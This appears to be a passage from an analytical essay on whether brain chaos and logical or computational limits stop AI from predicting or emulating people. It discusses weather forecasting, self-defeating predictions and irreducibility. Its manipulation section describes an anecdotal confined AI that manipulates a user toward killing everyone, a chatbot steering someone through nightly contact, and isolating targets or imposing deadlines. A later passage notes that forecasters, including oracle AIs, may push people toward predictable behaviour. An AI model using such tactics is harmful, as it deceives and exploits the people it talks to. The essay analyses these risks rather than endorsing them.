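Strong input can also make a chaotic network behave reliably for a while. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown, 2012) simulated 1,000 neurons that received the same fluctuating signal in every run but started from a different state each time. With a weak signal, the network was stable, and the example neuron fired at identical times in all 30 runs. With a stronger signal, the network became chaotic, but spikes still lined up across runs at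 many moments before drifting apart again.

The simulated rat cortex behaved similarly. When Nolte and colleagues gave it input like that from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, some spikes became repeatable to within milliseconds despite the noise. The same team noted in an earlier report, *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, that a good deal of variation remained and that activity driven by input diverged about as fast as spontaneous activity. The input seems to keep pulling the network back toward the same pattern of activity without removing the chaos. Brain activity might therefore be much easier to predict in somebody watching a film than in somebody lying awake in the dark.

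A network's output may also be more reliable than its spikes. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that works out which causes best explain a mixed signal. A very small amount of noise noticeably shifted the spike times but made almost no difference to the answers. Thirty times as much noise produced a very different pattern of spikes but made the answers only modestly worse. Fine detail averages out in this network, as coarse-graining requires, though its designers built it for one well-defined task.

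### Chaos or noise in scalp recordings

Most high-speed recordings of the whole human brain are electroencephalograms (EEGs), made with electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Researchers have looked for chaos in these signals since the 1980s, and they still disagree about whether the normal waking brain shows it.

One standard method turns a stretch of the recording into the path of a moving point, whose coordinates are the voltage now, a moment ago and a moment before that. If a handful of variables govern the signal, the path has a simple shape and adding more coordinates soon reveals nothing new, whereas if the signal is noise, the path looks more complicated with every added coordinate.

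*Does brain activity stem from high-dimensional chaotic dynamics?* (El Boustani and Destexhe, 2009) reviews the results for different brain states. In deep sleep and during epileptic seizures, the complexity levels off, as expected for chaos with few variables. When people are awake with their eyes open, or dreaming, it keeps rising. The signal in those states could be noise, or it could be chaos that depends on a very large number of variables, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

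Their own simulation shows the problem. They built a network of 5,000 neurons that follow fixed rules, with no randomness as it runs. In the state most like a waking brain, the standard tests could not distinguish the network's activity from a random process.

Looking directly for exponential growth doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can find two moments when the EEG looked nearly the same and measure how fast the signals separate afterwards, and the signals do separate in every state they have examined. But two moments with similar scalp voltages can differ in what billions of neurons are doing, so the signals would soon separate even in a stable brain that was receiving different input each time.

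Better evidence comes from varying a stimulus and measuring how the response changes. *Chaos in Humans* describes experiments that flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and people. Up to nine flashes a second, every flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve, only every fourth. Above fifteen, it never settled into a repeating pattern. This sequence of doublings is a typical route into chaos, and noise alone would be unlikely to produce it. However, the evidence covers only the retina's response to flickering light, so it doesn't show whether thinking is chaotic.

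In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024), Toker, Müller and colleagues used electrodes to record activity in and on the brains of people, rats and mice. They argue that the slow electrical waves of a conscious brain lie close to the boundary between stability and chaos, and that the waves move away from it under anaesthetic and during seizures. If so, the waking brain isn't strongly chaotic at this scale, and its slow waves might be predictable for longer than its spikes. This fits El Boustani and Destexhe's suggestion that large-scale activity can be more orderly than the neurons that produce it. But a slow wave averages the activity of many neurons, and this may remove the information that distinguishes one thought from another.

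### From spikes to behaviour

An extra spike can greatly change the pattern of firing without changing what the animal does. In the most direct experiments on this, researchers measure how many neurons they have to activate before an animal notices.

Dalgleish and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout for sugar water whenever they sensed that light was activating neurons in the whisker area of their cortex. The researchers started by activating many neurons, then reduced the number. Activating about 14 neurons was enough to make the mice lick more often than their usual rate of false alarms. With about 22 they were halfway to their best performance, and with about 37 they had nearly reached it. Around the middle of that range, each additional neuron raised the chance of a lick by about five percentage points.

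These are tiny numbers for a brain with tens of millions of neurons. The mice noticed the activation even though the surrounding network counteracted it. The more neurons the light activated, the more of their neighbours went quiet, so the overall balance of activity stayed much the same. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that this suppression helps the cortex ignore noise while staying sensitive to real signals.

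Fourteen neurons isn't a firm lower limit. The mice improved with practice, and in one comparison their response rate rose from 17% to 28% between two sessions, whether or not the light activated the same neurons both times. Dalgleish and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which animals could detect strong electrical stimulation of a single neuron, depending on the type of cell and the timing of its spikes. In other studies they cite, stimulating one neuron moved an animal's whiskers or switched its whole brain from one state to another.

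All these experiments used bursts of activity much stronger than one stray spike. The mice that detected 14 neurons had also spent many sessions learning that such a signal meant sugar water, while a stray spike in ordinary life has no such meaning. But a disturbance doesn't have to be noticeable to affect a decision. The friend with two job offers will never notice a synapse failing, but that failure could still be the first step towards her remembering, on Tuesday rather than Thursday, a conversation about night shifts.

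Nobody knows how often that happens. Over a week, a small difference has plenty of time to spread, but stable facts, such as the salary and the distance to her parents' house, also have many chances to pull her back towards the choice she was already leaning to. A single spike seems most likely to matter when the two options are almost equally attractive, and least likely when she would take the same job in 99 out of 100 reruns of the same week.

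Researchers could add a spike on half of the trials in a task where an animal chooses between left and right, then compare how often it goes left with and without the spike. This could show that the spike pushes choices in one direction, but it could easily miss a chaotic effect. Suppose a mouse would have gone left on 50 of the 100 trials with an added spike. If the spike turned ten of those lefts into rights and ten of the rights into lefts, it would have changed a fifth of the mouse's decisions, but the mouse would still have gone left 50 times. To detect the change, the researchers would need to know what the mouse would have done on each trial without the spike. Nolte's team could make that comparison in their piece of simulated cortex by restarting it from a saved state, but the simulated cortex doesn't make decisions.

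## What chaos rules out and what it leaves possible

Nobody has measured how often a stray neural spike changes a decision, but the brain's sensitivity to small disturbances may still limit what AI can predict. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object, so that "nothing would be uncertain" to it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no intelligence bound by the laws of physics could come close to this, even with unlimited memory and computing power.

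### The argument

Applied to brains, the argument has five steps:

1. Some of the brain's activity is chaotic, so small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have limited precision, models leave out outside influences, and heat and quantum effects disturb atoms in ways that nobody can fully measure.
3. Intelligence can't make up for the missing information. Better measurements help, but every tenfold improvement extends the forecast by the same fixed amount.
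4. In the brain, chaos typically doubles an error in less than a second.
5. Therefore no intelligence can follow the exact activity of a particular brain for more than about a second.

Chaos would soon make a copied brain diverge from the original. AI Impacts expects this to happen within about a second, even if the copy is as accurate as physics allows. Chaos inside single neurons could also make the copy harder to build, because a model might have to include their proteins or even their atoms.

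Heninger and Johnson think this would make people harder to manipulate. An AI couldn't reliably try a thousand sentences on a copy of someone and use the one that worked best, because the real person might react differently. It would also be harder to design an image or text that triggers one precise reaction.

Chaos has a less direct consequence for general AI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A complete emulation could do whatever a brain does, so many people treat the difficulty of emulation as an upper limit on the difficulty of general AI. That limit is less useful if emulation is much harder than they thought, or impossible. Heninger and Johnson also find it plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty, which an ordinary computer might not be able to reproduce.

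AI Impacts concedes that it is "clearly false" that people are unpredictable in general, since some brain activity isn't chaotic. It adds that even chaotic activity may have stable statistics. It also notes that people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works partly because their brains are alike.

### How long a copy stays in step

The one-second limit doesn't follow from the doubling time alone, because a forecast lasts longer if it starts with a smaller error. In addition, the doubling times AI Impacts gives come from epileptic seizures and the guinea pig brainstem, not from ordinary human thought.

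Noise may set a stricter limit. In Nolte and colleagues' simulation of rat cortex, two runs that started from the same state no longer resembled each other after about 400 milliseconds. It is therefore reasonable to guess that no one could predict individual spikes more than about a second ahead, though the evidence comes from a model of a small piece of cortex.

Chaos rules out an emulation that repeats exactly what the person would have done, but not one that behaves in a way typical of that person. If somebody could rerun the original brain from the same moment with different random noise, it would also diverge from its earlier run. AI Impacts considers mind uploading problematic because the upload wouldn't behave as the person would have. But suppose the friend with two job offers would take the hospital job in seven reruns out of ten, and her emulation would too. Then the emulation's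 choice would differ from hers no more often than her own choices would differ between reruns.

The concern about detail is more serious, because a model that leaves out something important could get even the typical behaviour wrong. Heninger and Johnson note that a simpler model may still work at a larger scale if the statistics of the small-scale chaos are predictable. For example, a modeller could replace thousands of ion channels with a random number that varies as much as they do. This fails if the channels' statistics also change unpredictably. AI Impacts says that the statistics of chaos in the brain often do, but nobody knows whether this prevents a simpler model of a whole brain from behaving normally.

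### What weather forecasts show

Weather forecasters make both kinds of prediction. Tracking means predicting what a particular system will do, such as where a storm will be on Thursday. Statistical prediction means estimating how often something happens, such as how many storms form in a typical September. Heninger and Johnson say detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. The averages remain useful for planning a holiday a year ahead.

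AI has recently improved forecasts of cyclone tracks considerably. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its WeatherNext model makes three-day cyclone forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, roughly a decade's progress at the previous rate. The comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, but Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model has since predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

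The model extended the forecast horizon by a day but didn't remove the limit. If the error in a storm's position doubles every two days, forecasters would have to cut the starting error by about 30% (1 − 1/√2) to gain one more day at the same accuracy, and cut the remaining error by another 30% to gain the next. A better model of how storms move can also reduce the error, but it can't supply missing measurements. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news story, Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center warns that individual models can still "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next.

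WeatherNext also produces 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone, up to 15 days ahead. If 300 of them hit a certain city, the forecast gives that city a 30% chance. This is a statistical prediction, but it starts from the current state of one storm, so it can be much more informative than the average for the season. A model of a person could make all of these kinds of forecast:

| Kind of forecast | A storm | A person |
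|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Where it will be on Thursday | What she will think of next |
| Probabilities based on the present situation | A 30% chance of hitting the city | A 70% chance of taking the hospital job |
| Long-run statistics | How many storms form in September | How often she phones her parents |

Someone's habits and values may be predictable for years even when their next passing thought isn't. A man who has eaten porridge every morning for ten years will probably eat it tomorrow, whatever crosses his mind beforehand. In The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, one researcher compares the brain to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's chaotic equations. Nobody can predict what state the system they describe will be in far in the future, but it always stays within a tiny part of the space it could occupy.

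AI Impacts goes further and suggests that after the first second, rules of thumb may predict people better than a detailed brain simulation does, just as climate records predict weather better than simulations do after ten days. That may be true of a single run, but a researcher could run an accurate emulation a thousand times with different noise, as forecasters do with a storm, and count how often the emulated person takes each job. Rules of thumb would predict better only if the emulation got those frequencies wrong.

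WeatherNext also works with surprisingly little detail. It uses data on a grid of 28-by-28-kilometre squares, 100 times coarser than the data traditional models use, and its developers don't fully understand why that is enough. A model of a person might likewise manage without data on every neuron. However, WeatherNext learned from nearly 5,000 past storms, while a model of a person has only one life of that person to learn from. Data from other people can fill some of the gap, but the best digital twins still have trouble with unfamiliar questions. Researchers also compared those twins' answers with the ones people gave when asked again two weeks later, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict a person's values ten years ahead.

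### Whether thinking needs chaos

AI Impacts argues that chaos is probably useful to brains, because otherwise evolution would have removed more of it. For example, activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a smell, with a different pattern for each smell it has learned. Chaos might let the brain switch between these patterns quickly.

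Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that chaos can't be what makes thinking work. People have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica, which they could hardly have done by accident. Their brains must contain something systematic, such as ways of learning patterns in the world, and a computer program could use the same principles. The only predictable benefits of chaos are those of random numbers, so a program that needed them could use a random number generator.

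The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) describes a model that helps test this. Taro Toyoizumi and a colleague gave a chaotic network of model neurons information about where an object was. One neuron fired for north, another for northeast, and so on. The chaos could make the active neuron change irregularly at any moment, but over time the firing still gave useful information about the object's location. The chaos helps by letting the network try out different possibilities. A random number generator could do that too, so the model supports Byrnes.

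Heninger answers that neurons behave very differently from the bits in a computer, and that the difference may matter. His comparison is to quantum computers, which can in principle factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Byrnes accepts that neurons could have a similar advantage, but sees no reason to believe they do. To show that they do, someone would have to identify a calculation that human thinking needs and that neurons can do much more efficiently than chips.

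Nobody in this exchange has identified one. Computers can also run chaotic equations, so even if the rabbit's brain needs chaos, a program might be able to reproduce what the chaos does. And AI systems have solved famous problems in mathematics without anyone first emulating a brain. The argument from chaos is therefore weak evidence against general AI. Byrnes agrees that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but thinks nobody should have expected such forecasts.

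### Planning and steering

Some critics object that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, people shouldn't be able to plan either. Yet couples book weddings a year ahead, and those plans usually work. Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos prevents all planning, so the disagreement is about how much predictable structure people have yet to find. For cyclones, there was enough left to find to extend warnings by at least a day.

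The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where people have to rely on rules of thumb. According to AI Impacts, their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and that executives may need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects chaos to reduce the benefit of extra intelligence but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

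An agent can also change a system instead of only predicting it. *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows how quickly tiny errors ruin a forecast of the ball's path, and concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play. But it also notes that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns it. The writer Gwern replies that the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they get tired. He adds that fast control can make up for poor prediction, as in experimental fusion reactors, where rapid adjustments contain a chaotic plasma.

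*Guiding Chaotic Orbits* (Otani and Jones, 1997) describes a general method physicists have for controlling chaotic systems. A chaotic system often passes close to regular, repeating paths that it can't stay on by itself. The controller waits until the system is near one of these paths, then gives it a push whenever it starts to drift away. Each push can be tiny because the system's sensitivity amplifies it.

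Controlling a chaotic system takes repeated corrections. According to AI Impacts, each correction has to come before the error has grown too large, and has to act on the same kind of thing that the chaos amplifies. Controlling the weather would mean adjusting it every day. Completely controlling a brain would take more than one input per second, and some of the inputs might have to be microscopic.

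A single push is much less reliable. In 1947, American researchers dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice on a hurricane to break it up. According to The Transmitter, the storm turned by 130 degrees and hit Georgia. Nobody could rerun the hurricane without the ice to see where it would have gone, and the researchers had no reliable way to push it back out to sea.

Brains may be easier to steer than storms because they regulate themselves. Several of the experts who spoke to The Transmitter say that brains usually return to normal after a disturbance, and some suggest working with the mechanisms behind this recovery. The researcher who mentioned Lorenz's equations notes that changing their parameters can remove the chaos. Similarly, a drug or magnetic stimulation might relieve depression without controlling any particular thought.

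### Manipulating a person

Heninger and Johnson are right that chaos rules out one kind of manipulation. In a story that AI Impacts attributes to oral tradition, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that nobody could follow, and by the end, the AI has factories that can kill everyone. The AI would have to track several people and their surroundings through a series of chance events, which chaos makes impossible.

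Ordinary manipulation needs much less foresight. If a message raises the share of people who sign a petition from 20% to 26%, sending it to 10,000 people produces about 600 extra signatures, even if nobody can predict which people it will persuade. The sender needs only an accurate estimate of the average effect, and language models can already predict many such effects in survey experiments.

Repeated contact makes it possible to influence one person without a long forecast. A chatbot that talks to somebody every evening learns from each reply how she is feeling and whether the last approach worked. It doesn't have to predict each thought or correct her thoughts every second, because influencing her doesn't require controlling every thought.

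A manipulator can also make a person more predictable. AI Impacts observes that anyone making plans has a reason to reduce the chaos involved. A manipulator could discourage the person from talking to friends who might change her mind, or set a deadline too short for her to reconsider.

Chaos offers some protection against manipulation. If an influence depends on constant correction, a person who breaks off contact may gradually drift away from where it was leading her, though this won't undo what she has already done, such as sending money. AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing people have carried out on each other, but had not done so. This would give a better idea of how far manipulation can go than measuring how fast errors grow between neurons.

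### When one thought changes a life

Statistical prediction is harder when a chance event also changes the statistics. This can happen in multistable systems, which have more than one possible long-term outcome. Kapitaniak (2006), in *Multistability as a source of unpredictability in dynamical systems*, gives the example of an inverted pendulum that can come to rest in more than one position, depending on how it starts. Near the boundary between starting states that lead to different positions, a tiny difference determines where the pendulum ends up.

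Small differences can also have large effects on a person's life. Suppose the friend is almost undecided, and remembering a conversation about night shifts tips her towards the start-up. She moves three hundred miles away, makes new friends and meets someone she later marries. That passing thought has affected how she spends her weekends for years, so her old habits are no longer a good guide to them.

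A forecaster who knew about both jobs could still prepare for this by making a separate forecast for each. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she takes the hospital job, in which case she would visit her parents on 80% of weekends, and a 30% chance that she takes the start-up job, in which case she would visit on 10%. The average is 59% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10), which is wrong for both jobs. The separate forecasts are more useful, and the forecaster can discard the wrong one once she has chosen.

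Some things may be the same in both lives. She might vote for the same party, lose her temper over the same things, and love her parents just as much, though she might phone them instead of visiting. A good forecast would separate these traits from the habits that depend on where she lives. Nobody knows how often chance thoughts send people into lasting new patterns, because we can't rerun a life without the thought.

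Prediction is hardest when the forecaster can't list the possible lives in advance. Heninger and Johnson call chaos non-stationary when its statistics change unpredictably. For example, the friend might have an idea on the train for a kind of business that doesn't exist yet, and spend the next twenty years building it. Before that journey, a model might have given a sensible probability that she would leave her job within ten years, but it couldn't have described her new work. It could learn her new habits within a few months of the change.

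## Limits from logic and computation

Even if brains weren't chaotic and someone could measure them perfectly, some predictions about people would still fail. A person who hears a forecast may change her mind because of it. A forecast may also depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, or take so much calculation that the event happens before the answer is ready. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied these limits, and most are narrower than they first appear.

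### Predictions that people can defeat

Suppose somebody tells the friend with two job offers that she will take the hospital job. She hates being predictable, so she takes the start-up job. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" when she cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about which option she gets. No prediction announced to her can be right, because she will always do something else.

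Scriven proposes a test to show that people can defy even a correct prediction. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is only one in 1,024.

A prediction can affect what a person does even if the forecaster never announces it. An insurer that refuses to cover a driver reveals that it expects the driver to crash, and the driver may then take more care. A person can also work out a prediction that nobody has revealed. Suppose the friend knows everything the forecaster knows about her and has time to make the same calculation. If the information implied that she would choose the hospital, she would discover this and choose the start-up. The information would then have implied something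 false, which true information can't do. Scriven concludes that a forecaster in this position can't derive any prediction of her choice, although somebody might explain the choice perfectly well afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that this proof assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what the friend will do, including how she will try to copy the forecast, and the friend has to repeat the forecaster's whole calculation. The more one of them calculates, the more the other may have to. If only the forecaster finishes in time, the friend has no prediction to contradict and the forecast can be correct. If the forecaster doesn't finish, the forecast is only a guess. For every person there may be a forecaster with enough computing power to predict her, and for every forecaster there may be a person with enough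 to avoid being predicted, but it doesn't follow that both could finish their calculations about each other.

This reply is especially important for AI, because the forecaster would usually have far more computing power than the person it is predicting. Someone deciding on a job offer can't repeat a data centre's calculation in her head, though she could do better with a comparable AI system of her own and access to the forecaster's data.

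The neuroscientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about brains. In *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960), a scientist writes a description of someone's brain and shows it to her. If it describes her breathing, reading it may excite her and change her breathing, but the scientist can allow for this by writing down the rate that the reading will produce. MacKay thinks the scientist can't make such a correction when the description covers the part of her brain that will take it in, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. He concludes that the description can be valid for a scientist who keeps it private, but can't be "the truth", because she would be wrong to believe it.

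The last step of MacKay's argument is doubtful. A note that reads "You will never see this note" is true as long as it stays in a locked drawer, even though reading it would make it false. The argument limits what a scientist can correctly tell a person about that person's brain, but it doesn't rule out predicting what the person will do.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes choose a public prediction that will be correct after people have reacted to it.

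Suppose a city announces what share of commuters will drive to work tomorrow. The higher the figure, the more people avoid the roads. If the city announces a share p, the share who actually drive is 0.8 − 0.5p.

| Share the city announces | Share who then drive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% |

The correct forecast is the value of p for which p = 0.8 − 0.5p. Adding 0.5p to both sides gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.53. Commuters' reaction to this forecast makes it accurate.

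A forecast that stays correct after it is announced exists whenever the reaction to it has no sudden jumps. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, the two shares are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reaction curve can't start below this diagonal, because no share is less than 0%, and can't end above it, because no share is more than 100%. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general version of this result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

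A forecaster can find a correct forecast without repeatedly correcting failed ones. Suppose that when a city forecasts that a share p of people will drive, 1 − p actually do. If the city announces 60%, then 40% drive. If it corrects the forecast to 40%, then 60% drive, and the corrections alternate forever. An announcement of 50% would have been right the first time. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem on this point in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), after a philosopher assumed that it required the corrections to settle on one value.

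Finding the right announcement can still be very hard. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must know how people will react and how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. In a passage quoted by Rochberg (1967) in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, they add that their argument has "nothing to say" about whether private prediction is possible.

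Some forecasts come true because people hear them. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Commuters avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers withdrawing their savings during a bank run are trackers. If a trusted forecaster predicts a bank run, customers may start one, and if the forecaster instead predicts that everyone will leave their money in the bank, they may do that. An accurate forecast is then poor evidence that the forecaster understood the customers, since a different forecast could have been just as accurate.

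### When reactions jump

Scriven objects that real reactions can be abrupt. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 5% of all voters will switch from her to the underdog if a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50% leaves her with 47% of the vote, and any other forecast leaves her with 52%, so no forecast is correct. If only 1% would switch, the forecaster could correctly announce 51%.

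In a letter to Times Higher Education, John Barrow of the University of Sussex objects that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to choices because they are discrete. The objection makes little practical difference in a large electorate, where one vote barely changes the percentage, but it is decisive for a single person who always does the opposite of what is forecast. The forecaster can announce that this person will take the hospital job or that she won't, and she has no option in between.

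It isn't clear how often jumps spoil real forecasts. Rochberg cites a review of election research that found no evidence of a large overall effect from polls and early results, though it couldn't rule out small ones. That research is from the 1960s, when few people could have received a forecast about themselves personally.

A forecaster can get around the jumps, in a limited sense, by choosing announcements at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event is always one percentage point more likely than announced if the announced chance is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single announcement is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each time to decide whether to announce 50% or a tiny bit more, the event has a 51% chance half the time and about a 49% chance the rest of the time. It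 therefore happens on about half of all occasions, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a computer can always efficiently find forecasts that are correct on average in this way, however abruptly people react.

Such forecasts can be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, they predict the event no better than a coin toss. If the forecaster announced a 100% chance instead, the event would happen 99% of the time. A forecaster who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to push people towards predictable behaviour instead of describing what they would otherwise do. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a similar problem with an "oracle" AI, which tries to accurately forecast a world that its forecasts can change.

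### Keeping the prediction secret

A forecaster can avoid all these problems by keeping the prediction secret, as long as the person can't work it out for herself. If the city in the traffic example never publishes its forecast, it only has to predict what commuters will do without one.

Acting on secret information makes it harder to keep secret. If a phone company offers discounts only to customers it expects to leave, people will soon learn to look as if they are leaving. For this reason, Scriven advises a forecaster with secret information about an opponent to save it until there is a lot to gain from using it.

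Someone who suspects that a forecaster is watching her can also choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. The forecaster will then be right half the time if there are two equally likely options, and a tenth of the time if there are ten. But the friend would have to choose her job by chance. Most people would rather have the job they want than surprise a forecaster, and Scriven accepts that his proof doesn't apply to them. The man who always has porridge for breakfast will probably eat it tomorrow even if he sees a computer's prediction that he will.

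### Knowledge that nobody has yet

*Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects history and nobody can predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow. The argument applies even if nobody hears the prediction. Its crucial step is the claim that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted, which Popper supports by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, anyone who clearly understood in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had the idea they were trying to predict.

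The argument applies only to predicting an idea in full, so someone in 1957 could have predicted that people would one day connect distant computers, without knowing how. It also doesn't apply to the many parts of life that don't depend on new ideas, such as how often the friend phones her parents.

Popper's argument also doesn't rule out one thinker having an idea before another. Suppose a mathematician will find a proof in September, and an AI system finds the same proof in June. From June, the AI can describe her discovery in full before she makes it. This doesn't contradict Popper, because the AI already has the knowledge. Teachers do something similar when they predict what a class will understand by the end of the week. But the AI still needs a good model of the mathematician to predict that she will find the proof.

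Thinking faster is less helpful when a discovery depends on an experiment. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, gives the example of a new drug. Even if we knew every molecular rule, the drug's effect on a whole body might be impossible to deduce, so somebody would have to run a trial and wait for the results. An AI could design a better trial but might not be able to predict its result.

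Popper's limit also applies to the AI itself, which can't fully describe its next discovery without having already made it. If AI systems do a growing share of the world's research, their discoveries will shape more of history, and even the fastest AI won't be able to forecast the parts that depend on them.

### Processes without shortcuts

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,500, in three operations. Computational irreducibility, a term from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, means that a process has no such shortcut. The only way to find its outcome is to work through its steps or do an equally long calculation.

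Human thought may be computationally irreducible, with no shortcut for predicting its outcome, but nobody has proved it. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that irreducibility in natural systems is an expectation, not a theorem, and that no general procedure can tell us whether a process has a shortcut. Often the only evidence that a process lacks one is that people have looked and failed to find it. A process may also have a shortcut for one question and not for another. For instance, we can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, but we have no such shortcut for predicting which molecule will hit a particular patch of glass at noon.

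Strong chess programs usually search through many possible continuations before choosing a move, but a model can play well without this search. Google DeepMind trained one with 270 million parameters to judge positions, using the evaluations of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest programs. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, the model played fast games at grandmaster level but was still weaker than Stockfish. A model that predicts people from their past behaviour may likewise do well while skipping most of the steps in their thinking, with some mistakes that a full simulation would avoid.

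Even if a brain has no shortcuts, a computer could still work through the same steps faster. Suppose the friend spends an hour alone, thinking about the two jobs. An exact simulation that ran 100 times as fast would reach her decision in 36 seconds. Irreducibility doesn't rule this out, because the simulation still performs every step. More chips speed up only work that can be divided among them. If each step has to wait for the result of the one before, the chips must also be faster.

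To predict a person by simulating her faster than real time, a computer has to start from an accurate model of her current state, because small errors may grow. It also needs information about what will happen to her during the period it predicts. For an hour in a quiet room, that may not be much. Over a week, however, she might talk to her parents and a former colleague, and the simulation can't include those conversations unless it also simulates the other people. Predicting her behavior in the real world could therefore require simulating everyone she meets faster than real time.

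### Foreseeing one's own decisions

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses the theory of computation to explain why people don't know what they will decide until they have decided. He treats a person deciding as a computer program that receives a question and either answers yes or no or goes on thinking for ever. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) calls this an idealisation, though Lloyd requires only that a computer could simulate the decision in principle.

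His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a program could perfectly predict every decider's answer to every question. Someone could then build a decider that uses this program to predict its own answer to a yes-or-no question and gives the opposite answer. If the program predicts that the decider will never answer, the decider answers immediately. The program is always wrong about this decider, so no perfect prediction program can exist.

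People don't think forever, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a deadline and counts silence at the deadline as a no. Prediction is then always possible, because the forecaster can simulate the decider until the deadline. But any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. If a method always finished before the deadline, a decider could use it to predict her own answer and still give the opposite answer in time, which would make the prediction wrong.

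"Longer" here means more steps, not more seconds. A computer that takes twice as many steps as a brain but performs each one 1,000 times as fast will finish much sooner. Lloyd accepts this, and imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and presents her with her own decision before she reaches it. He thinks this would be demoralising. She can't predict her own decision this way, because she would have to simulate the whole decision while also making it. An AI system has the same problem predicting its own decisions.

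Lloyd's proof shows that any method that can predict every decider must sometimes use at least as much computation as the decider does. He sometimes claims more than this, writing that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, put in at least as much computational effort as we do. An easier method can work for many ordinary people and decisions, as Lloyd's own example shows. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

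### People without a short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces exactly that data. A list of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Removing one bit from the length halves the number of possible programs, so fewer than one list in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the list.

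*AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligent AI would keep people as a source of information. It also argues that the shortest program that could reproduce a record of every moment and thought in someone's life might be as long as the record. The essay concludes that an AI could never perfectly simulate or predict a person from a shorter description.

A complete record of a life probably contains a great deal that no short program could reproduce. But people have habits, which make the record less random than a list of coin tosses and allow a shorter program to reproduce it. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest such program, known as the record's Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can simply measure how much of a life remains after all its patterns are accounted for.

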